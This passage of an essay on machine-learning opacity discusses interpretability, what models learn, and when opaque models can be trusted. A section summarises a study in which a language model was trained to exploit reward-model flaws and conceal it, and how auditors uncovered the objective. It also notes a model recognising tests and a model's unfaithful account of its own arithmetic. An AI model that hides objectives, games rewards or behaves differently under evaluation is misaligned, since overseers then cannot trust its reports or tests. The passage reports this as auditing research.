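| What has it learned? | The features of the data that its success depends on | Feature attribution; probing; sparse autoencoders; tests on new tasks | Changing the feature alone makes no difference to the output |
| Why does what it learned hold in the world? | The causes or mechanisms behind a pattern in the target system | Experiments on the target system | Changing the supposed cause does not have the expected effect |

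Someone who cannot answer the question about training faces Boge's how-opacity, and someone who does not know what a model has learned faces what-opacity. The question of how a finished model computes an output falls between the two, which is one reason people confuse them. The question about the world concerns the target system, and Jensen calls ignorance of the answer "mechanism uncertainty".

Training-data influence is the difference between a model and the one that training would have produced without a given example. Suppose a model predicts the average of its training data. If the data are 2, 4 and 9, it predicts 5. Without the 9 it would predict 3, so that example raised the prediction by 2. Retraining a large network once for every example would take far too long, so researchers often estimate the effect from the slopes of the loss. Søgaard warns that these estimates are generally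 unreliable and hard to evaluate. Which examples influence a network can depend on its random starting weights, even if the data and their order stay the same.

Circuit analysis tries to identify the parts of a network that together carry out a task, and how they are connected. Probing tests whether a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, can recover some quantity from a network's internal numbers. It became popular between 2016 and 2019, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks. Probing produced a long catalogue of information that networks contain. But a network can contain information that it doesn't use, so a successful probe is only a first step towards knowing what the network's output depends on. The survey also lists a weakness of sparse autoencoders: a different random start can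 lead to a different dictionary of features.

### A network that adds on a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, came close to answering all four questions for one small network. The network adds two numbers from 0 to 112 on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 = 37, because 150 is one full turn plus 37. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and they trained the network on 30 percent of them. It was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, but with only one layer. It soon got the training pairs right, but it took about 10,000 passes through them to get nearly all the other pairs right too, a delay known as grokking.

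They then worked out how the trained network adds:

1. It turns each number a into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle.
2. It combines the points for a and b into the point for their sum, using rules from school trigonometry such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
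3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum on the clock.
4. It does this for several values of k and adds up the scores.

With a single k, the best wrong answer would score cos(2π/113), or 0.998, barely below the right answer's score of 1. The main network in the study used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer only about 2.6.

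Wave patterns in the weights had suggested this method, and Nanda and colleagues tested it by altering the network. They found a simple formula with a single k for 433 of its 512 hidden units. Replacing the output of these units with the values from the formulas raised the loss by only 3 percent and left the accuracy unchanged. When they removed the waves for the five values of k from the network's scores, the network did no better than chance. Removing all the other waves reduced the loss by 70 percent.

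This answers the question of how the network computes a sum. It is easier to state what the network has learned, which is that the answer depends on the sum of the two numbers on the clock. Anyone could have found this by testing all 12,769 pairs, without discovering that the network uses circles. In this case, the question about the world becomes a question about mathematics, and the trigonometric rules answer it by proving that the method gives correct sums.

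*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same method in a recurrent network, a different type from the transformer, and confirms by altering the weights that the network depends on it. But other networks can learn to do the same sums in a different way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier evidence that changing the training settings can lead to quite different circuits, and looks for a more abstract description that would cover them all. Unlike the lamp's sum and difference networks, which disagree once someone installs dimmers, two networks that add correctly on this clock agree on every possible input, so we can find out that they work differently only by looking inside.

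### Good predictions without Newton's law

Researchers can sometimes learn a good deal about what a network has learned without looking inside it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the orbits of planets. They simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and gave the network each planet's position at regular intervals. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect.

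In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict orbits very accurately by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether their network had learned Newton's law. They reasoned that if it had, it should easily learn new tasks that depend on the law.

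They therefore trained the network further on small new tasks and looked at how it extrapolated. One task was to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, with 1 percent of the true forces as examples. The predictions were poor. They then trained it to predict the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find one that fitted its predictions. They repeated the search on five random samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. In one of them, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). That formula and two of the others leave out the distance between the two bodies, although under Newton's law doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. When they used a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law in every sample.

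Their tests on the board game Othello gave a more positive result. They took a network that had learned to predict legal moves and trained it further to reconstruct the board from the moves so far. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but it frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. This suggests that the network had learned just enough about the board to find legal moves.

The orbit results show that the network did not have Newton's law in a form it could apply to new tasks. It may still have contained information about forces that further training failed to use. Vafa and colleagues accept that they are testing how a model learns new tasks, not what its fixed internal numbers represent.

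Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, did look inside the network, and found a more basic problem. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, and the network began training without information about which intervals were adjacent. Liu and colleagues searched its internal numbers for the weighted sums that best recovered the coordinates, but the best R² was only 0.86, so a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Newton's law requires the distance between bodies, which a network cannot work out accurately without an accurate map of their positions.

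Liu and colleagues then trained their own transformers on idealised orbits. They used exact coordinates and added noise to the past positions so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the network received. The table gives the approximate R² for the best weighted sums they found.

| Past positions available | Force on the planet | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
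| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Two positions are enough for Newton's method, because the next position is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

Suppose a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1, in units where the acceleration there is also 1, and the time step is 0.2. The planet is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.980, −0.199) one step earlier. Its acceleration is (−1, 0), towards the sun. The formula gives its next position as (2 − 0.980 − 0.04, 0.199), or (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. Given 100 past positions, a network can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done.

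The networks that received more past positions also made better predictions, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Accuracy therefore didn't show which network had the better representation of the force. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with Newton's method would perform better in situations unlike its training data.

Their evidence about the networks has two limits. Recovering the force with a weighted sum shows that the network contains this information, but not that the network uses it to predict the next position. They also point out that they knew which quantities to look for because Newton and Kepler had already found them. A physicist studying unfamiliar data would not know what to look for in advance.

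### A language model's sum and its account of it

Language models are another possible source of explanations, because people can ask them how they reached an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024. They checked one of its accounts of how it reached an answer against the computation behind that answer.

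A single unit in such a model often responds to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement model, which approximates the original's internal numbers using 30 million features that are easier to interpret. For a given input, they drew a graph of how these features affect each other and the output. They treated the graph as a hypothesis about the original model and tested it by suppressing or swapping features in the original to see how its answers changed.

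Researchers found that the model used two parallel processes to add 36 and 59. One estimated the size of the answer by adding roughly 36 and roughly 60 to get something near 92. The other worked out the last digit, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which gives a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer.

When they asked the model how it had got 95, its reply described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Children learn to add this way at school, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used this method. The features they had found for the bare sum were also active when the model gave its answer in this conversation.

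The last-digit feature was also active in texts that did not look like arithmetic, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the feature does what its label suggests, because the last digit changed from 5 to 8, the last digit of 9 + 9.

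Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. They say the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and to do sums by a separate process. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how training produced the model, which a graph of the finished model can't confirm. To test it, someone could train models on texts that explain addition differently and see whether the models' explanations changed while their method of adding stayed the same.

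The model's account, that it carried the 1, is still a good reason to believe that the answer is 95, even though it doesn't describe how the model did the sum. Müller argues that when people ask why a system made a decision, they often want a justification rather than a causal account. For example, a bank customer whose loan application fails wants to know whether the reasons were good. Anyone can check the justification for a sum, so it does no harm there. But a justification for refusing a loan might be equally convincing and have had no influence on the decision.

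Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Even these cover only a small part of what happened in the model. Anthropic says in its summary of the research that its developers do not understand how models do most of what they do, although they ran the training. Barez and colleagues have since distinguished six approaches, one of which is research on models' self-reports, and they discuss how to validate such reports. The natural language autoencoders of 2026 do not rely on a model's replies, but their descriptions can also be wrong.

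### Explaining the model and explaining the world

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She says that "explanation" in this field means understanding how a model works, not how the world works. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) makes the same point and adds that such an explanation often comes from a second, simpler model that imitates most of the first one's behaviour.

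Rudin's remark separates the question about the world from the other three, a distinction people often overlook. But "how a model works" is still too broad. Vafa and colleagues found that their network had not learned Newton's law, though they did not find out how it predicts orbits. Nanda and colleagues' network had learned something anyone could state in a sentence, but finding out how it worked took a long investigation.

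An interpretable model also does not necessarily explain anything about the world. Facchini and Termine imagine a molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations lead to a disease. A decision tree and a deep network may both predict the disease, and a computer scientist will find the tree much easier to read. The biologist may consider them equally opaque, because neither shows the mechanism linking the mutations to the disease. The tree's readability supports a choice like Rudin's when a hospital wants to check what a model relies on, but it gives a biologist no reason to expect the tree to explain the disease.

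Philosophers of science disagree about whether a model can ever be an explanation of the world or can only help people find one. In *Model Explanation versus Model-Induced Explanation*, Lawler and Sullivan (2020) distinguish explanations that a model itself provides from those that scientists reach by working with a model, which they call model-induced. They argue that supposed examples of the first kind turn out on closer examination to be model-induced. If so, models are special because of how they lead people to explanations, not because of the explanations themselves. *How Are Models and Explanations Related?* makes a similar distinction and argues that a model can produce understanding even if it is not an explanation or part of one.

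This fits neural networks well. Suppose a physicist who had never heard of Newton studied Liu and colleagues' network with two past positions, noticed that one combination of its internal numbers falls with the square of the distance, and proposed a law of gravitation. The law would explain why orbits are ellipses, and she could teach it without mentioning the network. But she would first have needed to know what the network had learned. A model-induced explanation of the world can therefore depend on the answer to a separate question about the model.

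The same distinction applies to explaining a network. The replacement model for Claude and the formulas for the network that does modular addition are both models of other models, and each needs evidence that it matches its target. Lindsey and colleagues treated the graph of their replacement model as an explanation of Claude only after testing it by altering Claude itself. In Sullivan's terms, they were reducing the link uncertainty between the two models.

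### Short explanations and faithful ones

The complete list of a network's weights describes the network perfectly, but nobody can understand the list. Any explanation short enough to understand has to leave something out. Søgaard compares this with summarising a book. A one-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* has to drop most of the plot, and the shorter a summary is, the more likely it is to contain statements that the original does not support.

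He therefore proposes to look for the explanation with the lowest total cost, where

cost = mismatch with the network + λ × length of the explanation

and λ sets how much brevity matters. Suppose one explanation has 5 terms and is wrong about 5 percent of the outputs, while another has 50 terms and is wrong about 1 percent. If λ is 0.1, the short explanation costs 5.5 and the long one 6, so the short one is better. If λ is 0.01, they cost 5.05 and 1.5, and the long one is much better. A doctor who has a minute to decide would want a higher λ than an engineer looking for a rare fault.

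Making the network smaller rarely helps enough. Søgaard mentions methods that remove 19 of 20 parameters with only a small loss of performance, but a network with a million parameters would still have 50,000. Training is even harder to summarise, because every batch of data can change every weight. He suggests predicting the finished model, or only its performance, from a few general properties of the training data.

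The formula does not define what counts as a mismatch. If the mismatch is the difference between the explanation's outputs and the model's, the school method of carrying the 1 scores well under the formula, because it is short and gives the same answers as Claude wherever Claude adds correctly. But Claude does not add this way. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents what the original model actually computes, which is stricter than requiring the outputs to agree. It also requires completeness, meaning enough detail about the variables and values the original used. Whether the school method is a good explanation therefore depends on whether someone wants to predict Claude's answers or to know how Claude reaches them.

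Nanda and colleagues' network shows that a very short explanation can be quite faithful if the network has a simple structure. A sum of waves with the five values of k accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the scores the network gave to possible answers. When the researchers replaced the real scores with this sum, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the explanation did the task better than the network did. This suggests that the missing 5 percent was mostly noise for the task, but it also means that performance cannot measure faithfulness, because a perfectly faithful explanation would have included the noise.

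### Can one account answer several questions?

If the four questions need different answers, a method may succeed on one and fail on another. Gim uses Boge's distinction in *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI* to argue that this is common. According to Gim, methods reduce opacity in importantly different ways, and many mainly make the computation visible but leave the structure that a model has learned largely unexplained.

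The gap that Gim describes is a fair criticism of many popular methods, but not of every study of networks. It applies to maps that highlight the influential parts of an input. For the lamp, integrated gradients gave the same result for the sum network and the difference network, although the two use different features. The criticism applies less to experiments that change a supposed feature and check the effect, as researchers did with charge in protein models and with the last digits in Claude. Vafa and colleagues' tests reveal something about what the network has learned, even though they leave the computation entirely hidden.

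The opposing view is that one good account of a network's mechanism can answer several questions. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the example of the network that does clock arithmetic to argue that research on mechanisms helps people understand both how networks learn their methods and how trained networks process information.

Nanda and colleagues do provide evidence for this. Once they knew which five values of k the finished network used, they could go back through the training and measure how much it relied on them at each point. They calculated the loss with only these five waves, and separately the loss on the training pairs without them. This divided the training into three phases:

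- In the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training pairs and made no use of the five waves.
- Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it gradually came to rely on the waves, although its answers to new pairs were no better than before.
- Between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, it lost the memorised answers, and its performance on new pairs suddenly improved.

The network had learned the method well before its test results improved, but the memorised answers had been interfering with it. Anyone who looked only at the test results would have thought that the network discovered the method at the end. The researchers attribute the disappearance of the memorised answers to weight decay, because the method with circles needs smaller weights than memorising does.

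The description of the finished network made this discovery possible, but the researchers also needed copies of the network saved throughout training, and they had to train other networks with different amounts of weight decay. Their networks never generalised without weight decay or a similar penalty, and took much longer when the penalty was weaker. Even then, the researchers had no general way to predict when the sudden improvement would come. They also knew the right answers from the start, and their network used a single circuit for a single task. They acknowledge that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measurements apply only to small networks on this task.

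The opposing view is strongest for the questions of how a model computes and what it has learned. A complete and faithful account of the computation would also establish what the output depends on. For example, the two processes Claude uses to add 36 and 59 show both how it computes the sum and that its answer depends on the numbers' last digits and approximate sizes. A partial account shows less, because the untraced parts may respond to something else. It is harder to infer how a model computes from what it has learned, since different circuits can perform the same modular addition (addition on a clock).

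No account of a model's mechanism can settle the question about the world, except when the model's subject is mathematics. *Position* describes research on mechanisms as exact causal discovery on a model's computation. Researchers can set any number inside a network to any value, run it again and see what changes. They can rarely intervene this way on a patient or a planet. The causes they find are causes of the model's output. A perfect account of the skin-cancer classifier would show how a ruler in the photograph raises the score, but to find out why rulers appear more often in photographs of cancers, someone would have to watch clinicians at work.

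## Whether a model can be trusted while it stays opaque

A hospital may have to decide whether to use a classifier long before anyone can explain it. The case for using it anyway can rest on computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed for simulations. It builds on Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. In outline, the argument runs:

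1. A person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to give true results rather than false ones.
2. A computer method can be reliable even if nobody can check all its steps.
3. People can find out whether a method is reliable from evidence that does not require following the steps.
4. So people can be justified in believing the results of an opaque method.

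Goldman compares a reliable process to a good espresso machine. A good cup from an unreliable machine is luck, but a good cup from a reliable one makes a good cup tomorrow more likely, and the drinker doesn't need to know how the pump works.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence, counting verification and validation as one. All four could apply to the spring program.

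| Evidence | What it tests | For the spring program |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Whether the program solves the model's equations well enough | Compare its position after 0.3 seconds (0.882) with the exact solution (0.834) |
| Validation | Whether the results match the target system | Measure a real weight on a spring |
| Robustness analysis | Whether quite different models give the same result | Simulate the spring with another model of friction |
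| History of successes and failures | How the same techniques did in earlier projects | Find out that this method makes frictionless swings grow |
| Expert knowledge | Whether the assumptions and results make sense to people who know the field | Ask a physicist whether friction grows with speed here |

Two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy illustrate robustness analysis. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other treated the population of each area as uniform. Their predictions of when the epidemic would peak were close, but the second had 5 to 10 percent more of the population falling ill. The modellers traced this gap to the assumption of uniformity, so they had better grounds for believing the predicted timing than the exact size.

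Goldman does not require people to know that a process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek want scientists to give reasons for trusting the tests themselves. Schelling's model, for example, is no use if a faulty random-number generator sets up the board. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

### More than a track record

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the argument to medicine. They imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses, and argue that doctors can be justified in believing its results if it is reliable. They doubt that transparency can replace evidence of reliability, because a second program that explains the first may be just as opaque. That is a fair warning about heatmaps, but researchers can also test an explanation by altering the network, as they did with the last digits in Claude's sums.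 Durán and Jongsma also count transparency as one more indicator of reliability.

They also distinguish believing a result from acting on it. Suppose a reliable program predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because of the drugs' side effects. Both believe the prediction, and both put safety first. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) is similarly cautious in defining computational reliabilism. On its definition, a method's reliability gives people reasons to use its outputs when they deliberate and act, but new evidence can defeat those reasons.

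*Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) argues that high accuracy is not enough to make a model reliable. Durán's example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people. It scored 0.954, where guessing would score 0.5. When they shuffled the labels and trained it again, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, so it had not just memorised the photographs. Durán still denies that anyone is justified in believing its classifications, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances that the network does not account for. He therefore adds two further groups of indicators to technical performance: how well a method fits established science, and whether it holds up when scientists debate and replicate it.

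This makes the view more plausible, but it also brings back questions about what a model has learned. Durán can dismiss the face network because he knows it received only faces. If it had received whole police files, he would have needed to know which parts it used before he could compare them with what criminologists know.

### Trusting a microscope without the optics

Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors already rely on MRI scanners they could not fully explain. Philosophers of science usually use microscopes as the example. In *Microscopes* (1983), Ian Hacking argues that people need theory to make a microscope but not to use one. Hardly any biologists know enough optics to satisfy a physicist. Biologists learn to tell real structures from artefacts by working with specimens, for example by injecting fluid into one part of a cell and watching the needle go in.

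Hacking doubts that anyone understood how microscopes work before Ernst Abbe explained it in 1873, two centuries after people began using them. During that time, microscopes could also mislead their users. Into the 1860s, microscopists seriously debated whether certain globules were part of living tissue, and the globules turned out to be produced by the instrument.

The comparison between a network and a microscope is also limited. The physics of a microscope does not depend on the specimen, so experience with one kind of specimen is a good guide to the next. But training fits a network to a particular set of examples, and no comparable law ensures that it will treat a new kind of case the same way.

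### Four conditions from black hole imaging

In July 2026 Doboszewski and Elder proposed conditions under which astronomers can rely on an opaque method. The Event Horizon Telescope produces data faster than its astronomers can analyse them. They published their first image of M87* in 2019, from 2017 observations, and the next, from 2018 observations, only in 2024. Machine learning could speed up the analysis. But the telescopes sample only part of the incoming signal, so many images fit the same data, and an imaging method has to fill the gaps with assumptions.

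The four conditions are:

1. The training data must be large and varied enough to cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities. Otherwise the method may reproduce whatever its designers expected to see.
2. Researchers must keep track of biases that their choices could introduce, including the assumption that current theory describes the source correctly.
3. They must first test the method where they already have results from other methods.
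4. The method's results must agree with those of independent methods.

The first three are enough when there are earlier results to compare with, as when astronomers watch for changes in M87* at the resolution they already have. The fourth is for cases where there are no earlier results. Astronomers already apply the fourth to their ordinary methods. They trust the ring in the image of M87* because different methods all produce it, but they don't trust the exact positions of the bright spots on it, which vary by method.

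Doboszewski and Elder base the conditions partly on a search for asteroids in Hubble Space Telescope images. Volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails, and researchers used these to train a network, which then searched the whole archive. Of the 2,487 new trails it reported, astronomers confirmed 1,701. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that nobody needs to know how the network decides. But astronomers did not confirm nearly a third of the network's reports, so the case supports a slightly different conclusion, that the network and the astronomers deserve trust together.

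### PRIMO and the sharper ring

In 2023, Lia Medeiros and colleagues used a machine-learning method called PRIMO to make an image of M87* about twice as sharp from the same 2017 data. PRIMO takes 30,720 snapshots from simulations of hot plasma around black holes and extracts a set of basic patterns that can be added together to make images. It then finds the combination that best fits the telescope data. Each pattern contains both coarse and fine detail, so fitting the coarse detail also fills in fine detail that the telescopes could not resolve. Similarly, a method trained only on examples of two dimmers at the same level could measure one and fill in the other, but it would be wrong if someone set them differently.

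Doboszewski and Elder reach a mixed verdict:

- **Varied training data:** PRIMO does fairly well. A version whose simulated black holes all had one rate of spin could still reconstruct simulated images of others. Even a version built from random blobs worked, although it needed more patterns.
- **Tracking bias:** There is less cause for concern with M87*, which some of the simulations match well. It is a serious problem for Sagittarius A*, where astronomers cannot tell why the simulations fail.
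- **Familiar territory:** The researchers also published a version blurred to the telescope's normal resolution, which meets this condition. The sharper version does not.
- **Independent agreement:** This is hard to establish, because PRIMO's simulations assume a mass for the black hole that comes partly from the earlier image of the same data.

They therefore advise against relying on the extra detail. PRIMO's procedure is much easier to follow than a deep neural network's, but the simulations behind it are the source of the problem. So a fairly transparent method can deserve less trust than an opaque one with good independent checks.

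### Networks that stand in for simulations

Cosmologists can check their statistical estimates unusually well, by comparing them with the simulations they stand in for. They simulate how gravity pulls matter together into galaxies and clusters, and compare the results with the real universe to find out, for instance, how much matter it contains. This takes far more runs than they have computing time for, so Katrin Heitmann and her colleagues ran 37 simulations with different values of five such quantities and used a statistical method to estimate the results for values in between. On ten test cases, the estimates were within 1 percent of the simulated results. Another group used a neural network, which covered a wider range of values but needed about ten times as many simulations.

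The spring program is a small example. With γ = 0, it puts the weight at 0.880 centimetres after 0.3 seconds, and with γ = 1, at 0.884. Someone who had only these two runs could estimate 0.882 for γ = 0.5, which is what the program gives.

Doboszewski and Elder cite the philosopher Helen Meskhidze, who argues that cosmologists can gain understanding with the help of such networks because the physics is already in the simulations. This is also why the opacity does so little harm to trust, since the simulation defines the right answer and anyone who doubts an estimate can run the simulation for those values. But the network will repeat any mistake in the simulations, so comparing the two cannot reveal it.

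### Rules that agree until conditions change

The main objection to reliabilism comes from what-opacity. A model with a record of success was right in the cases people tested, but many rules can fit those cases and still give different outputs in others. The two lamp networks, for example, have identical records for ordinary switches but give opposite answers when both dimmers are at half.

Something similar happened in cosmology when Francisco Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues trained a network on galaxies from about 2,000 simulated universes. From a single galaxy, it could estimate the total density of matter in its universe to within about 10 percent. But a network trained on one family of simulations, IllustrisTNG, failed on galaxies from another, SIMBA, and vice versa. Doboszewski and Elder say the reason is hard to establish because it is unclear what the network learned, and they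 cite Boge's notion of what-opacity. More tests on IllustrisTNG galaxies would have improved the network's record without revealing the problem.

In medicine, such a failure can affect patients. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent of the NIH X-rays. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

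The researchers found that a network could tell which of the two places an X-ray came from more than 99.9 percent of the time. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above all the others would score about 0.86 without using any information about the lungs. To test whether the pneumonia network used an X-ray's origin in this way, they varied how common pneumonia was in each hospital's training data. When pneumonia was ten times as common in one hospital's data as in the other's, the network did better on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but not on those from Indiana.

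Ratti calls such errors shortcuts and points out that they are hard to anticipate, because people often cannot describe in familiar terms what a network relies on. The pneumonia network would have passed an ordinary test on held-out data.

### A hidden objective

Language models can pose the same problem less visibly. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have an objective that its users would not want. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of a person. Marks and colleagues gave their model documents describing 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these flaws and not to reveal that it did so.

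The model also exploited the remaining five flaws, although nobody had trained it to. On the 47 flaws it had been trained to exploit, it could have been following a list of separate habits or doing whatever reward models score highly. Only its behaviour on the five untrained flaws could distinguish between these two rules, and it supported the second.

Four teams who did not know about the objective then had three days to investigate the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

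Because only one team was in that position, the result does not prove that access made the difference. The researchers had also planted the objective, so there was something definite to find. Still, the study shows that a model can learn a rule that a competent team fails to discover from the model's answers alone, but that other teams can discover by looking at more than the answers.

### How far the reliabilist can retreat

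A good first reply for a reliabilist is to claim only local reliability, which Durán accepts may be all that a method has. IBM's Watson for Oncology had a good reputation in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. The pneumonia network could likewise be reliable for X-rays from the two places that supplied its training data, as long as the rate of pneumonia in each stayed about the same.

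Within such limits, testing works well even if nobody knows what the model has learned. Suppose a model gets 1 percent of cases wrong. The chance that it gets 300 random cases right in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So 300 successes in a row are good evidence that a model errs less than 1 percent of the time, whichever rule it uses. But this evidence applies to later cases only if they come from the same source as the test cases.

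The second reply is to add checks. Testing at an outside hospital exposed the weakness of the pneumonia network, and Doboszewski and Elder intend their first condition to prevent failures like the one with galaxies. Independent methods can also help if they do not share the same flaw. Two networks trained on X-rays from the same two hospitals might agree because both had learned to recognise the hospital.

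These replies don't help people decide which conditions count as tested. Staff at a hospital in Indiana might reasonably have thought that they were using the pneumonia network under tested conditions, because they too had chest X-rays of adults. But they would have been wrong if the network responded to differences between hospitals. Every new case differs from the test cases in countless ways, and people can tell which differences matter only if they know something about the features the model uses. People who try to vary the training data face the same difficulty, because they can't vary everything.

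Restricting the claim works even less well if a model can recognise a test, as Claude sometimes did in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' study. If the model then behaves differently, tests and ordinary use are different conditions, and running more of the same tests will not help.

### What trust can do without

None of these failures happened because people didn't know how training had changed the weights. The pneumonia researchers found the shortcut by comparing hospitals, and the auditing teams read the training data to find out what their model had learned, not to reconstruct each update. People can therefore trust a model that is almost completely how-opaque, although it often helps a great deal to know which data it was trained on.

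It can also tolerate what-opacity if errors can be caught another way, as when astronomers look at each asteroid trail or cosmologists rerun the simulation. Where nobody can check individual results, what-opacity is still acceptable if new cases resemble the tested ones in every respect that could plausibly matter, and if people keep testing as conditions change. Higher stakes call for stronger evidence of that resemblance, as Sullivan argues in discussing inductive risk.

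Outside those conditions, people need to know something about what the model has learned, but rarely everything. For example, a dermatologist who suspects that a classifier relies on rulers can cover the rulers in a hundred photographs and see whether the scores change. This test can only reveal shortcuts that someone has thought of, so a classifier that passes may still rely on something else in the picture.
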